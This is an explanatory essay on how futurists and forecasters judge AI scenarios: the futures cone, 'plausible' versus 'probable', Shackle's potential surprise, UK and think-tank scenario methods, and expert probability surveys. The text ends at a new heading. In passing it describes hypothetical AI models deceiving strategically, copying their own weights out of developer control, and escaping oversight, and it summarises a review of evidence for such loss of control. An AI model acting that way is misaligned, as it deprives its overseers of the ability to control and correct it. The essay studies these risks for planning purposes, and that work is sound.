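# Plausibility versus probability in evaluating AI future scenarios

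## Possible, plausible, probable and preferable futures

People who write about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly produce scenarios or forecasts. A scenario is a coherent account of how the future might unfold, written to explore, predict or recommend. A forecast gives the probability of a defined outcome by a given date. The UK government has published AI scenarios without probabilities, while AI 2027 and AI 2040 combine a detailed story with numbers. Whether a scenario needs a number is disputed, and much of the dispute is about what "plausible" means.

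Suppose that in 2030 an AI company hands nearly all of its research to its own AI models. Progress speeds up, the managers can no longer follow the work, and by the time they want to stop it, the company depends on it too much to do so. A civil servant drawing up contingency plans will ask whether this could happen. An insurer needs to know how likely it is. A voter may care mainly about whether the company should be allowed to try. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

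Futures studies, the field that examines alternative futures, has separate terms for these questions. *The Futures Cone, use and history* (Voros, 2017) defines a possible future as one that might happen, perhaps thanks to knowledge that nobody has yet (its example is warp drive). A plausible future could happen given our current understanding of physical laws and social processes. A probable future is likely to happen, usually because of current trends. A preferable future is one that somebody thinks should happen, however likely it is. Someone who can follow each step of the company story from today's conditions will call it plausible, but may still think it improbable and dread the outcome.

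### From Henchey's list to Voros's cone

Futurists such as Roy Amara had worked with three classes of futures: possible, probable and preferable. In 1978, Norman Henchey, a Canadian futurist (Hancock, 2019, *Futures thinking can pay off*), published a list that added a fourth class, plausible futures.

The diagram that now accompanies the list came from the US Army. In November 1986 the Army began studying where to station its forces in 2020, and the Strategic Studies Institute of the US Army War College supplied the scenarios. *Alternative World Scenarios for Strategic Planning* (Taylor, 1988) presented four of them inside a "cone of plausibility", with the present at the tip and the range of plausible futures widening towards 2020. An endnote credits the idea to two officers, Stephen Rutz and Robert McEldowney. Voros dates the cone to 1990, the year of *Creating Strategic Visions* (Taylor,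 1990), but it had been in print since January 1988. The 1990 work describes a course for future commanders and includes a second cone running back into the past.

Taylor counted a scenario as plausible if its trends, events and consequences followed in "a logical progression" from the present to the target year. Planners could check this by tracing the sequence forwards and then backwards. He wrote that his scenarios were neither forecasts, which he considered probabilistic, nor predictions, which he considered deterministic. He put four "wild cards" outside the cone: a major war, a natural disaster, a worldwide depression and "USSR becomes a democracy". He also assumed that no technological breakthrough would give one nation "the ultimate power of intimidation over all others". That assumption would have excluded many of today's AI scenarios from his cone before anyone had estimated their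 probability.

Less than four years later, the Soviet Union had dissolved. Two of the four scenarios had a Soviet Union in 2020, and one of those gave it a larger army. *Alternative World Scenarios for a New Order of Nations* (Taylor, 1993) revised the set, and "Muted Bipolar World" became "Muted Multipolar World".

This Taylor is not the philosopher Charles Taylor, though some web pages confuse the two. Tech4Future's *futures cone* page, for example, credits the diagram to "the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor". The biographical notes in the Army reports describe a strategic futurist on the War College faculty with more than 20 years of forecasting experience. A library catalogue lists the 1993 edition under Charles William Taylor, born in 1924, whereas the philosopher was born in 1931.

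In 1994 Trevor Hancock and Clement Bezold, writing about the future of health, arranged Henchey's four classes of futures in a cone diagram. Voros, then a foresight analyst at Swinburne University, adapted their diagram in 2000. He published a version in 2003 and had extended it by 2017.

### How to read the cone

Time runs outwards from the tip of the cone, and a slice at any date contains the futures for that date. Every probable future is also plausible, and every plausible future is also possible. Preferable futures cut across these classes, because people may want anything from the default future to one that others find absurd. People also disagree about which futures are preferable. Voros's favourite example is the Apollo 11 Moon landing, but Chambers, in *Around the future in eighty worlds*, points out that civil rights activists attacked the programme's cost at a time when many Americans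 could not afford food or housing.

Voros lists more classes of future than Henchey does. "Potential" futures are everything beyond the present moment, including what nobody can imagine, which lies outside the cone. "Preposterous" futures are those that people judge ridiculous or impossible. Voros added this class because some of his audiences refused to consider certain ideas. The "projected" future, at the centre of the cone, is the single business-as-usual extrapolation. He once included a "predicted" future, the one that somebody claims will happen, but dropped it because it discouraged people from considering the others. Wild cards, which he defines as low-probability, high-impact events, can fall in any class outside the probable.

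People make these judgements at a particular time, so a future can move from one class to another without itself changing. The Moon landing moved through most of the classes, from preposterous to projected, before it happened. Machines that converse fluently on almost any subject have followed much the same path. But not every preposterous future will become possible. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop, and no future AI will overturn the proof.

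*Time and Possibility* (2023), a University of Turku blog post, argues against drawing the plausible zone of the cone as widening with time. It defines a plausible event as one that follows from credible generalisations and a credible description of the present. Credible assumptions run out as we look further ahead, so the plausible zone should shrink and eventually vanish, well before the merely conceivable does. The post adds that a catastrophe could squeeze the whole cone into a thin line. The objection is sound, but it concerns the number of outcomes that someone can support with a decent chain of reasons, which falls with distance. Most illustrators have in mind the number that nobody can rule out, which grows.

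The area of a zone in the futures cone also does not measure its probability. Each shaded band in a fan chart of inflation has a stated chance of containing the outcome, but nobody has assigned such probabilities to the zones of the cone. A forecaster might assign 90% of the probability to a core that the illustrator has drawn as a narrow strip, so the broad outer rings are not evidence that strange futures are, taken together, likely.

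Published diagrams of the futures cone differ in how they arrange these categories. *How to visualise futures studies concepts* (Gall, Vallet and Yannou, 2022) compared 14 cones on 11 characteristics. All 14 had time running in one direction and a widening range of futures, but they varied on the other nine characteristics. Taylor puts wild cards outside the cone, while Hancock and Bezold show them among the scenarios at its far end. One design book flattens the cone into a triangle and puts preferable futures where the probable meets the plausible, a paper on climate teaching puts them between the plausible and the possible, and Voros lets them span every zone. A 1999 health handbook has an extrapolated future at the centre and a separate "most likely" future elsewhere. The three reviewers chose their sample by hand and do not call it representative, but it includes the versions that later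 authors copied. Their own revised cone improves on these by labelling the preferable region with who prefers it and why. Their review is less helpful on plausibility, because its third characteristic is a distinction between "probabilities or plausibility", as if the two were one scale.

### Two readings of "plausible"

van der Helm (2006), in *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility*, observed that futures practitioners often use "possible", "plausible" and "probable" interchangeably. The confusion over "plausible" is between two accepted meanings of the word.

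On what may be called the likelihood reading, a future is plausible if its probability exceeds some low threshold, perhaps 1% or 5%, though speakers rarely specify it. On the mechanism reading, a future is plausible if someone can trace how it would come about from the present without contradicting what is known. Plausibility in this sense has no numerical value. Taylor's "logical progression", Voros's "could" and the Turku definition all fit the mechanism reading.

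Taylor said his scenarios were not forecasts, but then wrote that the real future "more than likely" falls somewhere among the alternatives in the cone. That is a claim about probability, and a bold one given the collapse of the Soviet Union.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, including strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. It judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, meaning that evidence for it exists but the studies have serious weaknesses. Uuk and colleagues state explicitly that the phrase does not mean loss of control is unlikely, yet a reader who takes plausibility to mean likelihood will read it as a chance of a few per cent. They quote risk analysts who define plausibility as a mixture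 of likelihood and judgements about the supporting knowledge, but set that definition aside because uncertainty about AI makes likelihoods so hard to judge. Their scale is also stricter than a test of whether a mechanism is intelligible, since an intelligible mechanism backed by poor experiments can still be rated "speculative".

The table places four invented statements about AI in the cone under each reading.

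| Statement | Mechanism reading | Likelihood reading |
|---|---|---|
| Next year's best AI models outperform this year's. | Plausible | Plausible, and probable |
| By 2030 an AI model copies itself to servers outside its developer's control and runs there for a month. | Plausible, if each step holds up | Depends on the estimate and on the bar |
| In March 2029 a laboratory in Texas loses control of a model, a night-shift engineer raises the alarm, and the US Senate votes 61 to 39 to close the laboratory. | Plausible | Implausible |
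| The best AI systems of 2045 work on a principle that nobody has yet discovered. | Possible only | Plausible, perhaps probable |

The self-copying model is a typical hard case. One can list the steps: the model gets hold of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), moves them to another machine, and adapts to its new surroundings. Whether a system could perform them is an empirical question, and Uuk and colleagues found only two studies of it, with conflicting findings. Two people could agree on every step and still disagree about whether the scenario is plausible, because one of them puts its probability at 0.5% and requires at least 1% to call it plausible.

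In the Texas story, by contrast, every step makes sense and no part contradicts another. Its probability is still minute, because the month, the state and the vote would all have to turn out exactly as described. Every detailed scenario is improbable for the same reason, so none would be plausible on the likelihood reading if its details were taken literally. Those who use that reading therefore have to say which broader class of events the story represents and assign the probability to that class.

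The disagreement runs the other way for the undiscovered principle. AI research has changed its leading methods before, and a forecaster could reasonably give the statement better than even odds. Yet nobody can trace the path to it, because the path depends on a discovery that nobody has made. By Voros's definitions, that makes it possible but not plausible. This breaks the nesting of the cone, because somebody may judge this future probable even though it is not plausible on the mechanism reading. A defender of that reading could reply that "fields replace their methods" is itself a credible generalisation, and the Turku definition might count the statement as plausible on that ground. But that argument relies on a track record rather than a mechanism, as forecasters do.

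### Terms from forecasting

Comparing a scenario with a numerical forecast requires distinguishing the mode from the median. For a forecast of when an event will happen, the mode is the most likely year, and the median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The two can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives some AI milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2028, 15% in 2029, 12% in 2030 and 10% in 2031, and spreads the remaining 43% thinly over later years and "never". The mode is 2028, but the median is 2031, when the running total first passes 50%. A scenario in which the milestone arrives in 2028 would depict this forecaster's most likely year, even though the forecaster is 80% confident that it will not arrive that year.

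The probability of a chain of events is the product of each step's conditional probability, which is its chance given that all the earlier steps have happened. Ten steps at 80% each give 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%. This arithmetic underlies a complaint that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes to sceptics of detailed AI scenarios, that individually plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. The complaint does not hold on the mechanism reading of plausibility, because a chain of traceable links is itself traceable.

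Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If she is well calibrated, about 70% of the events to which she gives a 70% chance will happen. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, because a single outcome is very little evidence of her calibration.

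## The case for AI scenarios without probabilities

Scenario planning became known in business through the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, whose planners deliberately left probabilities out. Shell had found conventional forecasting of little use when trends broke. Before the oil crises of the 1970s, its scenario team, led by Pierre Wack, worked through a future with oil shortages, and the company cut its refining capacity while its rivals kept theirs. Derbyshire (2017), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, relays an explanation from Michael Jefferson, a former chief economist at Shell, that planners omitted probabilities because participants fixed on them and lost interest in examining futures that looked unlikely but could do great damage. A minister who reads "3%" beside an AI catastrophe may likewise drop the subject before anyone asks what the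 government would do.

Jefferson's account is believable, but he was describing his own company's practice. Shell's success is a single case, and it became famous because it turned out well. A fair test would also count the scenarios that misled managers.

*Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy* (Ramírez, Churchhouse and colleagues, 2017) describes a descendant of this practice called the Oxford approach. The approach separates an organisation's immediate surroundings, such as suppliers and competitors, from the wider context that the organisation cannot influence. Each scenario is a story about how that context might transform the surroundings. The stories are meant to help managers "reperceive" their present circumstances, an idea that goes back to Wack. The approach rejects probabilities because nobody can assign precise ones in turbulent conditions.

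Their main example is the engine maker Rolls-Royce. In 2016 about 25 of its managers spent three days writing scenarios for 2040, and the company reduced 12 scenarios to three over several rounds. Every investment proposal then had to explain how each of the three would affect it, and management rejected those that did not. This rule needs no probabilities, since a proposal has to address all three scenarios however likely each one is. But protecting a plan against a scenario usually costs money, and how much is worth spending depends on how likely the scenario is. The account is also not independent, because Churchhouse was a Rolls-Royce director until April 2017. The article documents that the company used its scenarios but doesn't show that its decisions improved.

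### Incomplete lists

The planners also have a logical objection to assigning probabilities, which add up to 100% only if the scenarios exclude one another and together cover every possible outcome. AI scenarios rarely meet either condition.

Suppose a planner considers five AI futures equally likely, at 20% each. A colleague then thinks of a sixth that is just as credible. Each future now gets 16.7%, although nobody has learned anything about the first five. Derbyshire, following the British economist G. L. S. Shackle, considers this a serious defect because new possibilities keep appearing in a changing world, and each one reduces the importance of those already listed.

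The usual remedy is to reserve some probability for "anything else". If the planner had reserved 20%, her five futures would have started at 16% each, and the sixth could have taken its 16% from the reserve without changing the others. With only 5% in reserve, the five would have started at 19% each and would have had to shrink to make room for the sixth. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, replies that nobody knows how large the reserve should be, and that people tend to make it too small. For example, someone asked for the chance of being delayed tomorrow may give a lower figure than the sum of her separate estimates for oversleeping, heavy traffic and meeting a friend on the way.

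He also gives an example about learning from evidence, in which a woman is estimating the share of red balls in an urn that she believes contains only red and black ones. She then draws a yellow ball. She had given yellow a probability of zero, which the standard rule for updating beliefs cannot raise, so she has to make a new list of colours and start again.

Dilution is less damaging than Derbyshire suggests. If the sixth future really is as credible as the other five, 20% was too high all along, and the five keep their order and relative weights. They lose only attention, which brings the argument back to Shell's point about how people read numbers. The objection also does not apply to every forecast. An AI model either will or will not copy itself out of its developer's control by 2030, and those two outcomes cover every possibility. Derbyshire more or less concedes this for single events,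 but answers that the number would still rest on present knowledge alone. Incompleteness is therefore a good reason not to divide 100% among a handful of scenarios, but not a reason to refuse probabilities for well-defined events.

Another of Shackle's arguments concerns decisions that destroy the circumstances in which people make them. Shell, for example, could not cut its refining capacity a thousand times to see what happened, the way one can toss a coin. Releasing the weights of a powerful AI model is also such a decision, because the developer cannot recall them. The argument rules out probabilities based on the frequency of past cases, but not those that express someone's degree of belief, as most AI forecasts do.

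### Shackle's potential surprise

Shackle proposed replacing probability with what he called potential surprise. The decision-maker asks how surprised she would be if a future came about while she still saw the world as she does today. A rating of zero means she sees nothing that would prevent it, and the top of the scale, say 10, means she thinks it impossible.

These values don't have to add up to a fixed total. The planner can give all five futures a surprise of 0, and when she adds the sixth, at 0 or at 3, she changes the other values only if the new idea gives her a reason to think differently about those futures.

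Spohn (2017), in *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory*, states Shackle's rule for "or" formally. Writing y(A) for the surprise attached to A,

y(A or B) = the smaller of y(A) and y(B).

On Shackle's scale of potential surprise, if a slowdown in AI progress would surprise an analyst at 4 and a sudden acceleration at 2, then "one or the other" has a surprise of 2, the lower of the two. At least one of an event and its opposite must have zero surprise, since nobody can expect to be surprised by both. Both can be zero, which is how Shackle represents having no view. Probability has no separate value for that state, because 50% also describes a fair coin.

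For "and", the axioms that Derbyshire reprints from Shackle's 1961 book lead to this rule:

y(A and B) = the larger of y(A) and y(B, given A).

The condition "given A" is essential. A ban on training large AI models in 2029 and a record-breaking training run in the same year might each be mildly surprising, but both happening would be astonishing. The rule is less secure than the one for "or". Spohn notes that Shackle tried several versions and never settled on one.

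Under this rule, a long story is only as surprising as its most surprising step. Ten steps with a surprise of 1 each have a joint surprise of 1, whereas the joint probability of ten likely steps can be small. The rule is close to a formal version of the mechanism reading of plausibility. To a forecaster, it seems to encourage a known error, since people already tend to overrate detailed stories.

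Potential surprise does not distinguish a one-in-a-million event from a near certainty, and an official dividing a budget among AI risks needs to tell them apart. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, no ticket's win is more surprising than any other's. Shackle's axioms require at least one outcome in a complete list to have zero surprise, so every ticket's win must have zero surprise. For any given ticket, the rule for "or" then also assigns zero surprise to the statement that one of the other 999,999 will win.

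In Shackle's theory, people choose between options by comparing two outcomes of each, rather than weighing every outcome. These are the gain and the loss that most attract their attention, given both size and surprise. In Derbyshire's illustration, an entrepreneur considering a $5,000 investment focuses on a loss of $10,000 at a surprise of about 3 and a gain of $25,000 at about 4. This keeps the worst case in view, which suits irreversible decisions. But Spohn finds little argument in Shackle for the "or" rule, and thinks Shackle's way of measuring surprise yields only an ordering. Derbyshire does not propose replacing existing risk analysis tools with the theory.

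### How the UK government chose its scenarios

The UK built its AI scenarios using a more practical method. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains how officials and more than 70 experts produced the first set in 2023.

1. They identified five critical uncertainties, meaning factors that are both important and hard to predict: AI capability, ownership and access, safety, use, and geopolitics.
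2. For each one they drew an axis between two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030.
3. Two outcomes on each of five axes give 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 combinations. They checked each outcome against every other and removed the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five that they considered most diverse and informative.
4. They wrote a full narrative for each of the five.

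The office published that set in April 2025 and replaced it in June 2026. The update separates worker displacement from AI adoption, because AI can be widely used without job losses. It therefore has six critical uncertainties. It treats constraints on progress, such as shortages of computing power, as part of capability. The office rewrote the evidence and all the narratives, and added a scenario with new themes, "Augmented Growth", to balance risks with opportunities. The other four scenarios are "Slow Burn", "Open Frontier", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off".

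The office put estimates of each scenario's likelihood outside the scope of the exercise. It says the subject is deeply uncertain, meaning that even the range of possibilities is unknown, and that calculating probabilities cannot resolve this. Two features of the scenarios support the decision better than that general claim does. First, the scenarios overlap, and the office expects the real future to contain elements of each, so it is unclear what would count as "Slow Burn" coming true. Second, they leave out any intervention by the UK government so that departments can test policies against them. A probability for "Take-Off" would therefore be the chance of that future if the government did nothing, but most readers would take it as the overall chance.

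The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used a similar method for its *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, which has a content cutoff of April 2025. The team began with nine yes-or-no parameters, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether at least 20 countries and regions have signed a binding safety agreement. These gave 512 possible combinations. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and revised these with a group of 20 experts. It considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it, preferring to help policymakers understand each future and the decisions leading to it.

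CFG did put other numbers in its scenarios, including yearly scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which a score of 1 matches a strong reference solution. For the end of 2025, its fastest scenario had a score of 1.21, which was also the median prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus. Readers who saw only a set of scenarios given equal prominence would not have known that the median forecast on this measure matched the fastest scenario.

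### Plausibility graded by evidence

A workshop's sense of what is plausible is hard for outsiders to check. In their review of the evidence on loss of control, Uuk and colleagues grade plausibility by the quality of the evidence and which way it points. They consider this more feasible than judging a probability.

Three of the reviewers independently rated each study "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient" on whether its test measures the property in question, whether the test covers all of that property, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. A majority vote settled disagreements. The ratings determine a label.

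| Ratings on the three questions | Evidence for the risk | Evidence against the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "reasonable", none "insufficient" | Highly plausible | Highly implausible |
| Mostly "caution", none "insufficient" | Weakly plausible | Weakly implausible |
| Any "insufficient" | Speculative | Speculative |

A further rule combines the studies of each property. For instance, one "highly plausible" study is enough to give the property that label, provided that no study offers weak or stronger evidence against it.

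Anyone who disagrees with a grade can find the rating responsible for it, which is an advantage over a workshop vote. However, the grade describes the state of research, so a better experiment could move a property from "speculative" to "highly plausible" in a week with no change in the AI systems themselves. The bottom label can also apply both to a positive result from an artificial test and to a study that found nothing. The rubric is well suited to deciding what to test next, but less suited to deciding how much to spend on protection.

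### Likelihood by another name

Sceptics can object that planners who refuse to state likelihoods use them anyway. Ramírez and colleagues define a plausible scenario as "neither too improbable nor too familiar", which sets a minimum probability without specifying it.

Planners make the same judgement when they discard combinations. CFG ruled out a state-backed race between the United States and China in a world where AI has not yet automated AI research, because governments would probably not treat AI as a security priority without the gains from that automation. This one judgement of probability removes 128 of the 512 combinations of the nine parameters, a quarter of the list. It is debatable, since governments do race for technology that does not yet exist, as the United States did with the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project.

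Planners can reply that many exclusions are matters of logic or relevance. CFG left out futures in which powerful open models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It said it did so because the misuse cases matter more to policymakers, not because the others are unlikely. In their final cut, the UK experts chose five of 13 scenarios for diversity and usefulness. But even an exclusion that seems to rest on logic can depend on a forecast. CFG held that, without an international agreement, one developer could not be a year ahead of all others while America's lead over China was under a year. That is true if the leading developer is American, but if it is Chinese, America has no lead and both conditions, read literally, hold.

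Likelihoods also reappear in the UK report's key findings. AI systems will "likely" operate more autonomously by 2030, and the market for the most advanced AI is "expected to remain highly concentrated". Yet in "Open Frontier", one of the report's five scenarios, many companies and countries compete at the frontier. A reader can infer that the Government Office for Science considers that scenario less likely than its inclusion in the set suggests. Having already judged some likelihoods, the office could have given a rough ranking of the scenarios with little extra work, along with a warning about the assumption that the UK takes no action.

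Some scenario scholars would accept such a mixture. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, traced the history of both terms, called the choice between them unproductive, and proposed a wider set of combinations. They describe their findings as tentative, and three years later Ramírez was still describing an approach that avoids probabilities. With such a mixture, a team can choose scenarios for their instructive mechanisms and still say roughly how likely it thinks they are.

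Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues want to move past both plausibility and probability, which they argue tie people to what they already know (*Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, 2025). They tested this online with 264 native English speakers who had degrees. Each participant studied diagrams of the forces affecting UK house prices and monthly COVID-19 deaths in England, saw a recent figure for each, and gave a high and a low value for a date some months ahead. One group had to give "probable" values, another "plausible" values and the third "surprising" values.

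"Surprising" produced the widest ranges on both topics. For house prices, the average gap between the high and low values was £174,000 to £213,000 for "surprising", £83,000 to £100,000 for "plausible" and £66,000 to £85,000 for "probable", depending on the complexity of the diagram. The "plausible" range for house prices was wider than the "probable" one (p = 0.039, on what appears to be a one-sided test), though the effect was small, and there was no significant difference for deaths. The abstract, however, reports no significant difference between "plausible" and "probable".

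A questionnaire at the end complicates the claim that people treat the two words alike. In the "plausible" group, answers about a compelling story, coherent causes and the absence of obstacles tended to cluster together, separately from answers about likelihood. This resembles the distinction between the mechanism and likelihood readings. These participants may have understood the difference and still chosen similar numbers, perhaps because nobody had told them how improbable a plausible value could be.

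The participants were not experts, and they worked alone for about 20 minutes, whereas a real scenario exercise involves days of discussion. The experiment also measured how far people stretched their estimates, not whether the extra range was useful. Asking for surprising outcomes seems to work better than asking for plausible ones at getting a group to consider more extreme possibilities. This approach is also compatible with probabilities, since a forecaster can estimate the chance of a surprising outcome once somebody has thought of it.

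## The case for putting probabilities on AI scenarios

A government preparing for several AI futures has one budget for all of them. Suppose a precaution costs 5 and averts a loss of 100 in one scenario, but is useless in the others. If that scenario has probability p, the precaution saves 100p on average, so it is worth buying if p exceeds 5%. Two officials who put p at 8% and 40% would both buy it, so their disagreement matters only if it also affects some other decision. If they put p at 2% and 8%, they would disagree about whether to buy it. For this decision, a planner may therefore only need to know whether p is above or below 5%. She can't avoid that judgement by not writing down a number, because rejecting the precaution as too expensive means acting as if p were below 5%.

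A tight budget demands more of her. Suppose she can afford only one of two precautions, each costing 5, and the second averts a loss of 40 in a different scenario. It is the better buy only if its scenario is more than two and a half times as likely as the first. Knowing that both scenarios are plausible does not help her choose. (All this assumes that she can measure the losses in the same units and that averages are the right guide, which many people would dispute for a catastrophe.)

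Words convey likelihood less precisely than numbers do. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, had a probability of about 65% in mind. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

A vague forecast also can't be scored afterwards. A writer who says only that an AI takeover "could" happen by 2035 gives no probability to compare with the outcome. Forecasters commonly score probabilities with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is (p − o)², where p is the probability given and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event 80% scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not, while someone who gives it 50% scores 0.25 either way.

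### Why detailed stories feel likelier

The conjunction rule of probability is that two things cannot be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

The statement "a government closes an AI laboratory by 2030" covers every case in which "a model escapes and a government then closes the laboratory by 2030", plus closures for other reasons. The longer statement therefore cannot be more likely than the shorter one. It may still feel more likely, because the escape supplies a reason for the closure, and people tend to judge likelihood by how coherent a story is and how easily they can picture it.

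Professional forecasters make this mistake too. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, and published the results in 1983 in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average answer (geometric mean) was 0.14%. A separate group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension, and their average was 0.47%. For a second pair of questions, the averages were 0.22% for a 30% fall in American oil consumption and 0.36% for the same fall with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

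Each person in Istanbul saw only one version, so nobody contradicted himself. People meet AI scenarios the same way, with no shorter version for comparison. Tversky and Kahneman found the error much less common when they asked other people to estimate counts rather than percentages, which suggests that the error depends a good deal on how the question is asked.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has spent decades scoring political forecasts, tested scenario exercises and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Participants estimated the probabilities of different futures for Canada, including the secession of Quebec, and for Japan, and worked through scenarios leading to those futures. After the exercise, they gave higher probabilities to the futures they had imagined without lowering the others enough to compensate, so their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures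 added up to more than 100%. In a made-up example, someone who starts at 70% for a united Canada and 30% for a break-up might finish at 70% and 50%. The effect was larger among the flexible, eclectic thinkers Tetlock called foxes, who were otherwise the better forecasters.

A scenario planner could take this as a reason to keep numbers out of the workshop, but forecasters answer that the inflation happens with or without numbers, and that Tetlock could detect it only because he had asked for probabilities that should sum to one. An inflated total is also easy to correct. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) checked that each participant's scenario probabilities summed to one, and let anyone whose answers failed a check revise them. But checking the sum doesn't show which scenarios someone has overrated.

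### The climate precedent

Climate researchers have also argued about whether to put probabilities on scenarios. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 without assigning probabilities to any of them. Climate models using these scenarios projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100.

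Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected in *Nature* in 2001 that policymakers could not judge how serious a range like that was, and would guess. To show how much the guess mattered, he calculated the chance of warming by more than 3.5°C and got either 23% or 39%, depending on which combination of scenarios and climate models he treated as equally likely. That same year, within months of the IPCC declining to supply probabilities, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper weighted the emissions scenarios equally and published a 90% range of 1.7 to 4.9°C.

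Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that probabilities in natural science rest on repeated experiments and measured frequencies, whereas the 21st century can't be repeated and emissions depend on what societies choose to do. They feared that Schneider's approach would replace acknowledged uncertainty with spurious expert opinion. Their point about choice is the stronger one, because a probability for a high-emissions future includes a guess about the very climate policy that policymakers want the probability to help them set. Forecasters can avoid this problem by making the estimate conditional on a policy. The point about frequencies, like Shackle's about unrepeatable decisions, doesn't apply to probabilities understood as degrees of belief.

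The dispute returned over a later high-emissions pathway, RCP8.5. Many researchers and journalists presented it as "business as usual", the future to expect without new climate policy. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that this was misleading. The pathway's developers had meant it to explore an unlikely, high-risk future, and it required a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. It led to almost 5°C of warming, whereas Hausfather and Peters expected about 3°C under the policies of the day. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the pathway later that year, noting that its cumulative carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had matched the real total to within 1%. But the different pathways had hardly begun to diverge over those 15 years.

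Climate researchers have largely accepted Hausfather and Peters's argument. The IPCC said in 2021 that the likelihood of such high emissions was low, and the researchers designing the next round of climate-model experiments, led by Detlef van Vuuren, have chosen a lower top scenario because they now consider the old level implausible. They mean that it is unlikely, since no known physical law rules out burning that much coal. Part of the change came from cheaper renewable energy and new policies, so a probability stated in 2011 would have needed revising. But a stated probability of 5%, for example, would still have made it hard to call the scenario business as usual. The UK's AI scenarios have no probabilities, so their readers lack this protection against mistaking an unlikely future for the expected one.

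### Slow, moderate or rapid progress

The fullest attempt to put numbers on AI scenarios is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It surveys computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, alongside members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). The institute described three possible levels of AI capability at the end of 2030.

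- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours.
- In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs of up to five days, and runs laboratory systems that make rapid but not revolutionary advances.
- In the rapid one, no human freelance software engineer can outperform it, and it compresses years of research into months or days.

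A capability counts only if AI can exercise it about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional. Adoption does not matter.

In the first wave, in 2025, panelists estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as "best matching the general level of AI progress". These estimates are expected vote shares, not probabilities. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose "slow" will answer 30 whether she is 51% or 99% sure of it. The institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, presented the average answer as a 28% chance of slow progress. The institute changed the wording after readers objected.

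LEAP asked about the scenarios again in February and March 2026, using a shortened version of the survey in which Karger and colleagues had asked for probabilities. The table shows each group's median answer, with the range of the middle half of answers in brackets. The medians need not add up to 100%.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 231 experts | 24% (12–31) | 50% (40–60) | 20% (10–30) |
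| 55 superforecasters | 26% (15–34) | 54% (48–62) | 15% (10–28) |
| 706 members of the public | 28% (20–35) | 49% (40–55) | 20% (15–29) |

Asking which scenario is the best match also deals with the objection that scenario lists are incomplete, because one of the three descriptions will always be the closest. But it makes the labels broader, so "rapid" has to cover worlds far stranger than the one described, and "slow" has to cover a complete halt in progress.

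The groups' forecasts differ less than those of their individual members. A quarter of the experts put the probability of rapid progress at 10% or less, and another quarter put it at 30% or more. The estimate also depends on which experts are asked. The median economist in LEAP gave rapid progress a 20% chance, while the median among the 69 economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues between October 2025 and February 2026 was 10%. That gap would matter to a planner with a threshold of 15%, which falls between the two medians, but not to one with a threshold of 5%.

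Numbers also let an analyst find the source of a disagreement. Karger and colleagues asked experts for economic forecasts under each scenario as well as overall, then split the variation in the answers into parts, which they could not have done with narratives alone. The experts differed mainly over what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less over whether it would arrive.

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), LEAP experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median estimate was 1% if progress to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Multiplying these by the scenario probabilities gives about 0.24 percentage points of risk from the slow scenario and 1 point from the rapid one. This calculation is crude because it combines medians from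 different surveys, but it suggests that the rapid scenario should get about four times as much of a safety budget as the slow one, even though the experts consider it slightly less likely.

### Attaching short-range questions to scenarios

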